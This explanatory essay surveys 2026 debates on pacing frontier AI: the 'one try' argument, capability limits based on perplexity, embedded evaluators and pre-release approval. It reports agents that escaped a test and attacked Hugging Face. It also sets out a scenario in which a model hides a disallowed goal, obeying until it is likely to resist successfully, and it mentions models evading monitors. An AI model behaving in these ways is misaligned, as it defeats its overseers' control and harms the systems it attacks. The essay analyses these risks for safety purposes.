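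Lessons from one system must also apply to its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that this was not true in 2023, when models could not deceive people or attack computers to any serious extent. Slowing down then to study the dangers, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, developers learn the most from systems that are already risky to deploy.

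Amodei also reports that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. This leaves less time for harm from one model to appear before the next model arrives.

He draws a second lesson from the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so by the standards of iterative deployment this was a useful failure. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On that estimate, developers have less than a year to find a fix that works on models they have not built yet.

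### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such warnings can be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide AI development into the time before any system could overpower humanity and the time after. They argue that developers can experiment only in the first period, while they can still switch a system off, study it and try again. The safety methods then have to work on the first attempt in the second period, because a single failure would leave nobody to try again.

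Yudkowsky and Soares compare deploying powerful AI to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can retrieve it for repairs. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, worldwide.

A model's clean record could mislead its developers. Suppose a model has a goal that its developers would not allow. It achieves 60 percent of the goal if it obeys them, all of it if it resists and succeeds, and none of it if it resists and fails. Resisting achieves more on average only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. While improvements raise that chance from 10 to 59 percent, the model obeys every time and the developers record perfect behaviour, but at 61 percent it resists and will probably succeed.

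The confidence-horizon formula does not apply here, because it assumes that a faulty system fails at a fixed rate. In this example, the fault always stays hidden below the threshold, so no number of harmless tasks there changes P, the prior confidence that the fault does not exist. If we assume the worst, that the fault is certain to cause a catastrophe above the threshold, the chance of no catastrophe is P.

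Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that developers could increase capability in small steps instead of jumping from harmless systems to unstoppable ones. If they strengthen safeguards along the way, each new model will face monitors that worked on a model only slightly weaker. A faulty model may also misjudge its chances of resisting successfully and try much too early. If this happens in one run in 10,000, a million runs will produce about 100 failed attempts for the developers to study.

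One reply is that a small step in capability may bring a large change in behaviour. In the example, a difference of two percentage points turned obedience into resistance. Developers also don't know in advance which step will matter. When OpenAI published a chart of its models' progress, Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, more or less agrees. He expects "further transformative capabilities" without knowing what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make early failed attempts rarer.

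Present evidence can't settle this dispute. Models have acted against their developers' wishes early and clumsily, as in the Hugging Face attack, which supports the reply. But a record of failed attempts can't include attempts that a model held back from making. How much weight the record deserves therefore depends on how likely we thought it was, before seeing the record, that a model would hold back.

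Amodei thinks that likelihood is low, or at least that developers can make it low. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection matters because the calculation uses Amodei's belief as P, and a clean record cannot provide a value for P.

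### Proving safety before operation

A proof made in advance would not depend on a record. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an inspectable proof that the AI meets the specification in every case the world model allows. The proof may instead set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

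The heater from the simulator example is simple enough to verify by hand. The world model is the range of possible warming per setting, the specification is that the element stays below the temperature at which it burns out, and the proof is the calculation that no setting up to 6 can heat it to that temperature. The proof covers even the first turn of the dial, and it would also cover a superintelligent controller, provided that the controller could affect the element only through the dial.

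If the real element warms faster than the model allows, the proof is still correct for the model but does not apply to the real heater. This is the main objection to the whole approach, because nobody can write down an accurate model of a city or an economy, and even a small error at each step can add up over a long run. Writing the specification is no easier, because "do no harm" is not a formula, and a designer who lists particular harms will leave some out.

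Proponents reply that many useful systems do not need a model of everything. A controller for one pump needs only a model of the pump, the pipes and the likely faults, all of which engineers can model well. A program that sorts medical records needs only the definition of its programming language, which people wrote and can know exactly. In such cases, a very capable but untrusted AI could search for a design and a proof that it meets the specification. People would then have to trust only the world model, the specification and the proof checker.

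Progress is most visible in software. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met those specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this kind of work, and on 27 percent in Lean, a more general proof checker. AI has since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check.

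This makes verification easier, but it helps much less with the world model. An engineer with a faster prover still has to find out how hot the element gets. Proof before operation is therefore feasible for code, simple machines and limits around an agent, such as a filter on its outgoing mail. For an agent that acts freely among people, it mostly moves the cold-start problem into the world model, which someone still has to justify with evidence.

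### Limits on capability

Developers keep building stronger models during this dispute, but some now propose set points at which to stop. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a company pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

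The post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this the same as having no limits. But companies have sometimes paused voluntarily. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports a delay at Anthropic.

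OpenAI's proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over text outside the training data. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

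Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. Perplexity directly measures how well that predictor predicts, so it might track general ability even when particular tests become too easy. Pachocki wants developers to stay within limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

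Comparing companies takes care because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff quickly replied that this is easy to correct. The auditor can divide the total log loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

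### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures and explained why loss is not enough for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure applies to a model after pretraining and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give the figures for four OpenAI models:

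| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, though a change in how the company splits text into tokens may have distorted the chart. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect today.

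Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is not sure it does, and treats the slowdown as an upper bound because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit did not restrict.

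Kaplan expects that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning. He thinks this could make models less safe, because reinforcement learning carries more risk of teaching bad behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones helped to cause some recent incidents.

The measure is also easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite. A milder trick would be to make the model reserve half its probability for a meaningless token. This would halve the probability of every correct token, raising the loss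 by ln 2 (about 0.69) and doubling the perplexity. Deleting the meaningless token would immediately restore the original perplexity.

An auditor who could read the training code would catch either trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new training objective that happens to worsen the score. They also warn that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. If a company then broke the limit, or someone stole the algorithms, capability could catch up very quickly. That would turn many small steps into one large one, the case Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

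Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard can improve and even a temporary slowdown gives more time. Kaplan doesn't reject it either, but he would track loss together with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two measure the danger more directly than loss does, since a model that can evade monitors may be able to corrupt the evidence about everything else.

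At best, a capability limit supports the assumption that capability grows in small steps. It leaves open whether behaviour also changes in small steps, and what would justify going past the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. He would rather cap computing power, or require a delay before deployment.

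### Outside assessors inside the companies

Any limit needs somebody to check it, so Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. They verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

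Anthropic has given this kind of access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. According to the company's *An Update on Independent Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

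Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work most relevant to the one-try argument. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. They will study whether training rewards this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If a model's reasoning shows a plan to wait, developers could discover an attempt the model held back. But they could do so only while models reason in a form people can read. Pachocki's milestone for passing the first limit might be a successor to that kind of monitoring.

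NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts Altman's pledge of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the pilot falls short of the pledge, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they plan to do. Apollo Research, however, secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which helps readers judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

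Embedded assessors make it more likely that someone outside the company's management sees a danger before the next step. But they can see only what is within their scope during their weeks on site. If they report a danger, it is still up to the company, or someone with power over it, to stop the training run.

### Approval before release

So far, the pressure on companies has mostly come through voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company that finds the commitments too burdensome can drop them, and it will be most tempted to do so when a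 rival is close behind.

A law could remove that choice. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. It had not become law by 4 December 2026, when *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared it with two other proposals in Congress.

Requiring a regulator's approval would make a pause between steps binding and give the decision to someone who does not profit from the release. But the regulator would have the same evidence as the developer, a clean record that may not apply to a stronger model, and would have to decide how much proof to require. A strict standard might block every advanced model, while a loose one would approve any model that had passed the usual tests.

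Approval at release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training, during tests or while the developer's own staff use it. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. Amodei's outline for legislation would apply before release. It would require embedded evaluators and set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement completely. States could still pass stricter rules, and companies would be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability adds little protection against the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because nobody would survive to sue.
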